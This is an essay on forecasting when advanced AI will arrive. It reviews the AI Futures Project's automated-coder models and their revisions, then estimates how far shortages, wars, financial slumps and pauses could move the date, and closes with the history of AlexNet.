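The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the most frequently updated successor to these models. The model still measures progress in effective compute, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much advanced AI requires. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that benchmark results have become better evidence of this than biology.

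The first milestone in the model is the automated coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the project calls research taste. The model runs many simulations with different inputs. In each, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but the supply of compute for experiments limits how much that research gains from faster coding.

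Until the summer of 2026, the model used only time horizons to set the threshold for an automated coder. The forecaster extends METR's trend and guesses what task length corresponds to the milestone. Nobody knows the right length, or even whether a finite one exists. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. In December 2025, switching to a constant doubling time moved Kokotajlo's model date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034.

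Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. In a simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t ÷ doubling time in months)

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, so the estimates imply an automated coder in May 2028.

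The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay fixed, this disagreement about the present moves the forecast by two and a half years, from autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4 to spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

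The third anchor is revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster extends that relationship and guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue tracks ability less closely because it also depends on the developer's profit margins and the share of its compute that serves customers.

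With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave similar dates, which he found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is worth less than it would be between separate teams, because the three methods share one model of how compute and research grow, and the same person chose the inputs. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that suited their existing views. They also adjust the model's output by judgement. In August 2026 their final forecasts for the automated coder were:

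| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the latest. Lifland set his median later than the model's to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

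### A year of revisions

The December 2025 model put the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, about five years later than the April model behind the group's AI 2027 scenario. Very little of this change was a response to events. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks it down using Lifland's inputs. About two years came from estimating a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and counting the compute that experiments need added about another year. The rest came from revised inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

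The next three revisions all moved dates earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cite new models that continued the recent fast trend and a revised version of METR's test. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Going from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires about ten doublings, so that change alone moves the forecast about 15 months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him, and he cut the task length he required for an automated coder from three years to one, which moves the forecast about six months earlier still.

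The August update, which added two anchors, moved Kokotajlo's median earlier by roughly another half-year and Lifland's by slightly less. The authors said their views had changed little.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. In August, even Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

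Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*.

One of their methods was to keep only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which reached the milestone at a median date of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use surprising evidence, but those simulations were at the edge of the model's range of outcomes, and the model had just failed a test. Requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May as well gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027, based on research taste, to mid-2028, based on the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported.

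The starting figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. The news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. Published curves support the 1.9, but outsiders have much less evidence that AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. If AI's share were only half, the 1.7 would fall to 1.45.

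### What the revisions imply about the ranges

The new medians all fell within the earlier ranges, so the revisions don't prove the ranges wrong, but they do suggest that Kokotajlo's was too narrow. His median moved by about two years between December 2025 and August, when his range was a little over three years wide. His December median was close to his 90% point in August.

Lifland's range was much wider, but by November his forecast had also moved toward its early end. In August he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027. By November his median for the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, was in 2027. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability for an event should rise from 10% to 50% no more than one time in five. One such jump is therefore unremarkable, and so is one 4% surprise, since anyone who checks a dozen independent predictions has about a 39% chance of finding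 at least one. A five-year shift in one direction followed by years of movement in the other, all within twenty months, is harder to attribute to bad luck.

A reader asked in December whether the range should narrow as another year of data came in. The AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that it could widen if progress looked slower, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. Lifland's range narrowed from 57 years to 43 between December and August because its far end moved from 2085 to 2070. It is hard to see what anyone could have learned about the 2070s in eight months, so the late ends of these ranges are better read as a rough allowance for the whole approach being wrong.

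Cotra's error and the November surprise were both mistakes about the present more than about the future. Anthropic's acceleration had begun around October 2025, before the project published its December model, and the forecasters misjudged it for a year. Some of the evidence was already public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. Even so, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

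The next correction could go the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, compares these forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the real tasks that AI can handle reliably are much shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If the essay is right, the time-horizon anchor overstates AI's progress. The objection applies less to the uplift anchor, which is meant to describe real work, although the surveys behind it may also be too favorable to AI.

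### As fast as technically feasible

All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters added this condition because they had been unclear about it, and some of them had been assuming the opposite. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both sets therefore leave out delays from new regulation, an agreement among companies to hold back, a treaty, or a government decision to wait, so they are not forecasts of when an automated coder will actually appear.

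Every omission of this kind biases forecasts toward earlier dates, because development cannot go faster than is feasible. Kokotajlo's August median gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027. If there were a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown would rule that out, the real probability would be 35%. The condition covers accidental delays less clearly. The delay from a war that cut off the supply of chips, for example, would not be deliberate, but the war would change what is feasible.

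Assuming that governments won't intervene makes the forecasts harder to test. If they do intervene and an automated coder arrives in 2033, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast missed because the model was wrong or because of the intervention. The forecasters are themselves trying to bring about an intervention, since they used the November update to call for a pause.

The choice makes sense for a model of this kind, because compute and benchmark trends contain little information about what legislators will do. But the model therefore omits the political events most likely to depend on a few people's decisions. It also follows a single leading project without specifying which company runs it or under which government, so it forecasts timing but leaves open most of how AI development will unfold.

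## How far a single event could move the date

Forecasts that leave out wars, financial crashes and treaties are still useful if such events would move the date by only a few months. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how far they could move it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose advanced AI needs a million times more effective compute than today's best systems use, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Nobody knows the real gap, so this is only an example. Suppose also that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten gives for the years since 2020. In natural logarithms, the distance to the threshold (L) is 13.8 and the drift (μ) is 2.37 a year:

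mean wait = L ÷ μ = 13.8 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 5.8 years

Accidents enter as they do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, with each year adding a random shock of typical size σ. The date on which the walk first crosses the threshold then has this standard deviation:

standard deviation of arrival date = σ × √L ÷ μ^1.5

Over 5.8 years the shocks add up to about 2.4σ. Dividing this accumulated error by the drift, as with technology costs, gives about 1.0σ in years.

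If σ is 0.5, effective compute grows between 6.5-fold and 18-fold in a typical year, and the standard deviation of the arrival date is about half a year. If σ is 1, typical growth is between 4-fold and 29-fold, and the standard deviation is about one year. A σ of 1 is a generous allowance for luck, since even the erratic cost of DNA sequencing had a σ of only 0.83.

Mistakes about the other inputs matter more. Moving the threshold by two orders of magnitude shifts the date by 1.9 years. If effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected, the wait would be 10.8 years. Their error about compute growth moves the date about five times as far as a large amount of ordinary bad luck would.

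The calculation assumes independent shocks, a fixed threshold and constant drift, and each assumption could fail. If half of each year's departure from the trend carried over into the next, the standard deviation would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 years when σ is 1. The threshold could move if developers found a route to the same capability that relied less on training compute. Constant drift is probably the weakest assumption, because AI already speeds up AI research, while spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever.

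### Losing ground and losing speed

A level shock that divides effective compute by a factor f causes a fixed delay:

delay = ln(f) ÷ μ

Losing two-thirds of all effective compute makes f equal to 3 and delays the date by a little under six months. Losing 90% delays it by about a year. These losses are enormous, but the delays are short because effective compute grows tenfold a year. The same formula applies to gains, so a discovery that made training ten times more efficient would bring the date forward by about a year.

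A growth shock lengthens the whole remaining wait. If the drift halved today and never recovered, the wait would double to 11.7 years. If it halved four years from now, with 1.8 years left, the delay would be only 1.8 years.

Most real slumps end, and a temporary growth shock leaves behind a fixed delay:

delay = length of slump × (1 − drift during slump ÷ normal drift)

If growth runs at half its normal rate for two years, the date moves back by one year. A forecaster judging how far a war or a crash would move the date therefore needs to know how long growth would take to recover, which can matter more than how much hardware the event destroyed.

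| Change | Effect on an expected wait of 5.8 years |
|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly shocks, σ = 0.5 | about 0.5 years either way |
| Ordinary yearly shocks, σ = 1 | about 1 year either way |
| One-off loss of two-thirds of effective compute | 0.5 years later |
| Drift halves for two years, then recovers | 1 year later |
| Threshold two orders of magnitude higher | 1.9 years later |
| Growth of 3.6-fold a year from now on | 5 years later |
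| Drift halves permanently | 5.8 years later |

The loss of a chip factory would reduce the supply of compute but wouldn't directly affect algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth combines 3.6-fold growth in training compute with a 3.0-fold gain from algorithms. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, and algorithms kept improving as before, the wait would be 8.0 years. If algorithmic progress halved too, the wait would be 11.7 years. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers need ever more compute to keep finding better algorithms.

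### If compute slows, does everything slow?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use compute:

yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current algorithms, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E stopped growing while A kept rising, that rate would fall towards zero. In the long run, algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing.

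Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the observation that compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. In their model, the two growth rates are therefore proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. If human researchers count as a separate input, and their number keeps growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6-fold a year, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

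Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and many of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers call the evidence limited. It also doesn't test the assumption that matters most here, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Both have grown steadily, so, as with Wright's law, we can't tell from the data what would happen to one if the other slowed.

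One estimate of the delay uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then first complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. For week-long tasks at a 50% success rate, the delay is only two years, because more of the progress happens before the slowdown. But if each increase in compute brings a smaller benefit than the last, as the flattening line may indicate, that two-year delay grows to seven years.

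The slowdown comes from a company's own financial plans, so it doesn't require an accident. The forecast's exact dates are now outdated, because time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling it was based on.

The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. It assumes that a shortage of compute limits research, so a million AI researchers would add nothing unless they had more chips for experiments. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI's help, fits this assumption poorly. In the model, progress can nearly double its pace only if the growth of compute nearly doubles. Faster compute growth may be part of the explanation, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected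 to double its spending on compute between the first and second quarters of 2026. But if METR is even roughly right about AI's contribution, the model overestimates how much a shortage of chips would slow progress.

### The helium shortage of 2026

A recent war has tested how well the chip industry copes with the loss of a supplier. On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, an industrial city in Qatar that produced about 30% of the world's helium. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and no other gas does these jobs as well at a tolerable cost. *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* (Tom's Hardware) warned in March that the shortage would affect chip plants within weeks. Helium prices had already risen by 40 to 100%.

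Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

Yet the shortage had little visible effect on chip production. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in April that it had safety stocks and expected no near-term impact, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC reports 58% jump in profit*. After ten weeks, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

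In November a chemist said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she hadn't heard of any company closing its plants, though one chipmaker in Minnesota said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. TSMC's net profit for July to September was a record, 68.7% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

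This is good evidence for substitution, though chipmakers replaced the sellers and not the gas. They used their stocks while they found other sellers, and they could probably outbid many of helium's other users, such as people filling party balloons. A forecaster who had known in January that 30% of an irreplaceable input was about to disappear might have predicted a large delay to AI, and would have been wrong. But the shortage only shows what happens with an input that other countries also produce and that companies can store. Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk* points out that governments could release oil from reserves when the war cut supplies, but no such reserve exists for chips.

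### Many chip designers, one manufacturer

Nearly all of the world's AI computing power depends on a single manufacturer in Taiwan, and about 60% comes from Nvidia's chips, according to a report described in Taipei Times (2026). Google's chips are a growing alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of those shipped through Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. AMD also sells AI chips and OpenAI has designed its first, but Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* traces AMD's newest system and OpenAI's chip to Taiwanese suppliers too. Buying from two designers therefore protects a developer if one of them makes a mistake, but not if Taiwan is blockaded.

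Losing TSMC would hit nearly all the leading developers at once, so they couldn't make up for one another's losses, and the damage would last for years. Building a chip plant takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that projects already under way would give the United States only about 10% of the world's chip output by 2030. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* explains that some chips made in America still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final step that connects them to other components.

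Chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working, so losing Taiwan would mainly slow the growth of compute. In a simple, extreme case, compute would stop growing for four years and then resume its old pace. If algorithms kept improving 3.0-fold a year, advanced AI would arrive about 2.1 years late. If algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would be closer to four years.

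Leading developers could reduce the effect by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with an eighth of the total could in principle increase its compute eightfold without new chips, which is about 1.6 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. But the five best-resourced developers together already used somewhat less than half, so as a group they could at most slightly more than double their compute, which is about six months of growth.

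This reserve is shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

The date of the first advanced system would depend on how much compute the leading project could obtain. A government that responded to a war by pooling the surviving chips in one national project might avoid much of the delay, but this would also change who builds advanced AI and under what rules. China might also gain ground, because its regulators are already considering whether to stop Chinese companies from using foreign chip plants, including TSMC's. The war could therefore have a very large effect on how and by whom advanced AI is developed, even if it moved the date only moderately.

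A small risk of losing Taiwan's chips would change a forecast made today mainly by making very late dates more likely. American intelligence agencies said in their latest public assessment that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing the chips is 2% each year, or about 11% over a wait of 5.8 years. Even if the loss always caused a four-year delay, the risk would add less than half a year to the average wait and only a month or two to the median. Someone who compares only median forecasts would miss the greater chance of very late dates.

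Some milestones may also be close enough to reach with existing hardware. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a short story from April 2025, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory, which stops the growth of compute for about five years. Yet a few months later, a Chinese AI trained on the remaining chips is somewhat better than its developer's best human researcher. The story is not evidence of how likely these events are, but it correctly illustrates that a shortage of new chips delays only the milestones that existing chips cannot reach.

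### Money, electricity and memory

Investment is probably the easiest part of the trend to interrupt, because it depends on what a few companies and their lenders expect. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the yearly growth of effective compute into a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from algorithms. If investment stayed flat, the yearly growth factor of 10.7 used above would fall to about 4.3, and the wait would lengthen from 5.8 years to 9.5. If algorithmic progress also slowed in proportion to compute growth, the wait would be about 19 years.

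A temporary slump would delay the date far less than a lasting one. Two years of flat investment followed by a return to the old trend would delay it by about 0.8 years, or 1.4 if algorithmic progress slowed too. A forecaster who expects a bubble to burst therefore also needs a view on whether and how soon investors would come back, as they did after earlier slumps in other technologies.

A financial shock would probably affect most AI developers at once. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to almost 1% of world output and most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said that a slowdown by the biggest buyers would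 quickly affect chipmakers. If chipmakers then postponed new plants, the chip shortage could outlast the slump by several years.

Trouble at a single company, by contrast, can change which developer leads without moving the date much, because others can take over its equipment. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to its competitor Anthropic. When a developer fails or falls behind, a stronger rival may make better use of its chips.

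Shortages of electricity and memory tend to slow AI development steadily rather than disrupt it suddenly, as an accident would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that energy is unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030. It also judges that chip production could by then support a model trained with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, while the present trend requires only 10,000 times. These conclusions depend on continued investment, which the report names as a major uncertainty.

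The price of using an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and TSMC's managers said in October that demand for AI chips was still far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). So far, buyers of phones and other consumer goods have borne some of the cost. Developers have found ways to do more with each chip. In the year to November, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

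These shortages have already affected the data forecasters use to estimate the trend. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. A forecaster who lowers the measured growth rate to account for scarce power or memory therefore risks counting the same problem twice, unless they expect it to get worse. But shortages do make accidents more disruptive, because an industry that is selling everything it can make has no spare output to replace that of a lost factory.

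The leading developers' compute may grow more slowly even if nothing goes wrong. Once they can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. If that meant 2.5-fold growth a year instead of 3.6-fold, and algorithmic progress were unaffected, the 5.8-year wait would lengthen to 6.9 years. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth once their share stops rising would require spending to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

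### Pauses, laws and treaties

A deliberate slowdown could affect every developer at once, and no other supplier could make up for it. The length of the delay would depend on what governments or companies agreed to stop.

A pause in research that allows companies to keep building data centres may cost much less time than it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose progress depends on all the research compute it has used so far. If that compute grows at a rate γ, a pause changes the date of a later milestone like this:

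e^(γ × new date) = e^(γ × old date) + e^(γ × end of pause) − e^(γ × start of pause)

Suppose compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the laboratory stops research for one year, starting two years from now. A milestone due just as the pause begins arrives a full year late. One due a year after that is about five months late, and one due five years from now is about two weeks late. The delay shrinks because compute grows so fast that most of the research done by any date was done in the last year or so. A year lost earlier therefore removes little of the total.

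In this model, a setback causes a much smaller lasting delay than in the random walk, where lost progress is not made up later. The model probably understates the delay, because it assumes that compute alone drives progress. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and more chips can't always shorten that sequence. But some catching up after a pause is plausible, and it could be dangerous. The paper cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could allow extremely fast progress once the agreement ended. A pause might then have little effect on the date of advanced AI while leaving people less time to react as it approached. If the agreement also stopped the production of new chips, developers would have no such stockpile, and the delay would be closer to the full length of the pause.

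The length of the delay also depends on which developers the rules bind. Experts generally think that America leads China by a matter of months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If a law stopped only American developers, a Chinese company might reach the same capability not long after they would have. The delay could be longer than the present gap suggests, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Chinese developers are also accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones, and they might slow down without new American models to learn from.

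Companies and governments also find ways around restrictions. American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips, but trade records are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown among the possible obstacles to further progress, but warn that commercial pressure and international rivalry might override it.

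An agreement between the United States and China that covered both research and chip production could delay advanced AI for as long as it held. It would need a way to check that neither side was secretly building more data centres. The industry's dependence on a few suppliers, which also makes a war over Taiwan so dangerous to it, would make this easier to check, because inspectors could count most of the world's advanced chips as they left one company's plants.

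## What the history of AI shows about accidents

AI's history includes events that the people involved remember as turning points. The best documented is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Two graduate students and their adviser at the University of Toronto won by a wide margin with a neural network later called AlexNet. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Most computer vision researchers had dismissed this approach before the contest, but they switched to it within a year or two.

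### Three projects that met in 2012

AlexNet needed a huge collection of labelled pictures, a fast and affordable chip, and a way to train the network. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how different people had produced these three things for different reasons.

The pictures came from Fei-Fei Li, who started the ImageNet dataset at Princeton in 2007. She had noticed that vision programs did better when they learned from more varied examples, and she wanted pictures of every kind of object people commonly see. She was hardly thinking about neural networks. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay,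 and using it cut the time to two years. The finished dataset had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, but when she presented it at a conference in 2009, it got only a poster session. She set up the contest to attract interest in the dataset. The winners in 2010 and 2011 barely improved on earlier work, and she began to wonder whether the project had failed.

Nvidia made its graphics chips for video games, which need many simple calculations at once. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought scientists might use the chips to simulate weather or look for oil. In 2006 the company therefore announced CUDA, software that lets programmers run other kinds of calculation on the chips. Investors disliked the expense. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, though that was also the year of the financial crisis. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three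 years.

The training method was much older. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in a network's output to calculate how each connection should change. In the 1990s American banks used networks designed by Yann LeCun to read cheques, but neural networks did badly on larger and more complex pictures, and many researchers gave up on them. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in 2024, Hinton says that most people in AI thought the approach was hopeless and basically refused to let its supporters publish in their journals. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write in the prologue to a reprint of their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that a leading vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks.

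*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) recounts that Alex Krizhevsky trained the network on two gaming chips in his bedroom at his parents' house. In the contest, the correct label was missing from the Toronto entry's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but even a single one had an error rate of about 18%, so the victory didn't depend on one lucky training run.

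Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Google bought the three AlexNet researchers' company for $44 million within months, and Nvidia's chips became standard for training neural networks.

### How accidental was AlexNet?

Very few people made the decisions that led to AlexNet, and they could easily have decided otherwise. Krizhevsky had started his doctorate to put off getting a coding job, according to Quartz. His fellow student Ilya Sutskever realised that Krizhevsky's code could handle ImageNet, an idea he says was "highly non-obvious" at the time. Hinton resisted at first, because he preferred networks that could learn without labels. Krizhevsky then needed six months just to match existing programs, during which a less persistent student might have given up, and another six to reach the winning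 result.

The usefulness of graphics chips for neural networks also looks like luck. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) calls it a "hardware fluke". Engineers had built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had too few customers to pay for their development. Sales to millions of video game players, who had no interest in AI, paid for the development of graphics chips.

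A rough calculation suggests that this luck saved seven or eight years. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, estimated that ordinary computers had become 60,000 times faster in the twenty years to 2011, and that graphics chips gave a further gain of 50 to 100 times. A 60,000-fold gain in twenty years is about 1.73-fold a year, and ordinary processors improving at that pace would have needed those seven or eight years to catch up with the graphics chips.

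The real delay would probably have been shorter for anyone who could afford more processors. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, among other things. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. So without graphics chips, a large company might still have made the breakthrough not long after 2012, but two students working in a bedroom could not have.

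There is also good evidence that rivals were close behind. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) had already used graphics chips to train convolutional networks like AlexNet, which look for the same features in every part of an image. By January 2011 they had the best published results on three standard tests. Later that year, their Swiss laboratory's networks won four image-recognition contests. On traffic signs, the networks made half as many mistakes as people did.

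Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led that laboratory's work, describes AlexNet as a variant of his team's system in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). He has an obvious interest in claiming priority, but the contest results don't depend on his account, and the Toronto paper itself acknowledges that the designs are somewhat similar. Hsu explains that the Swiss victories changed few minds because they involved much smaller datasets. Since ImageNet was available to anyone and its contest took place every year, someone else would probably have won with a similar network within a year or two if Krizhevsky had taken a job in 2011, though this is only a guess.

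The idea of using graphics chips was not rare either. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) cites a neural network that ran nearly twenty times faster on a graphics chip in 2004. Until CUDA was released in 2007, programmers had to disguise their calculations as drawing operations, but several groups used the chips anyway, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). In 2009 Hinton told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's graphics cards.

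Neural networks were also succeeding in speech recognition without ImageNet. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes a network from 2009 that was only slightly better than the best existing system. Within a few years, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google had jointly written an overview of the method. But the early successes all used minor variations of one recipe, so they are better evidence of how quickly a good result spreads than of how many groups would have found it alone.

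### Waiting for the last ingredient

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, doubts that AlexNet was a sudden leap of insight. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he says that LeCun would have found AlexNet's design and training method "extremely recognizable" in 1989. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and image searches possible. He finds it hard to name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

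Karpathy also tested the idea by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network, which learned to read handwritten digits. The original took three days to train, while his version took 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added improvements discovered over the following 33 years. With the same amount of training data, these cut mistakes from 82 to 32 out of 2,007 digits. After that he ran out of ideas that helped, and concluded that further progress would need a bigger network, which a 1989 computer could not have trained. This is a small experiment on an easy task, and it leaves out newer methods that matter only in large networks. But it suggests that someone who went back to 1989 knowing all the modern methods would soon have been stuck.

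As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean thought that 64 processors instead of one would be enough to make neural networks useful. He now estimates that they needed about a million times more computing power.

When a breakthrough needs several ingredients, its date depends on two things:

date of breakthrough = arrival of the last ingredient + time until somebody combines them

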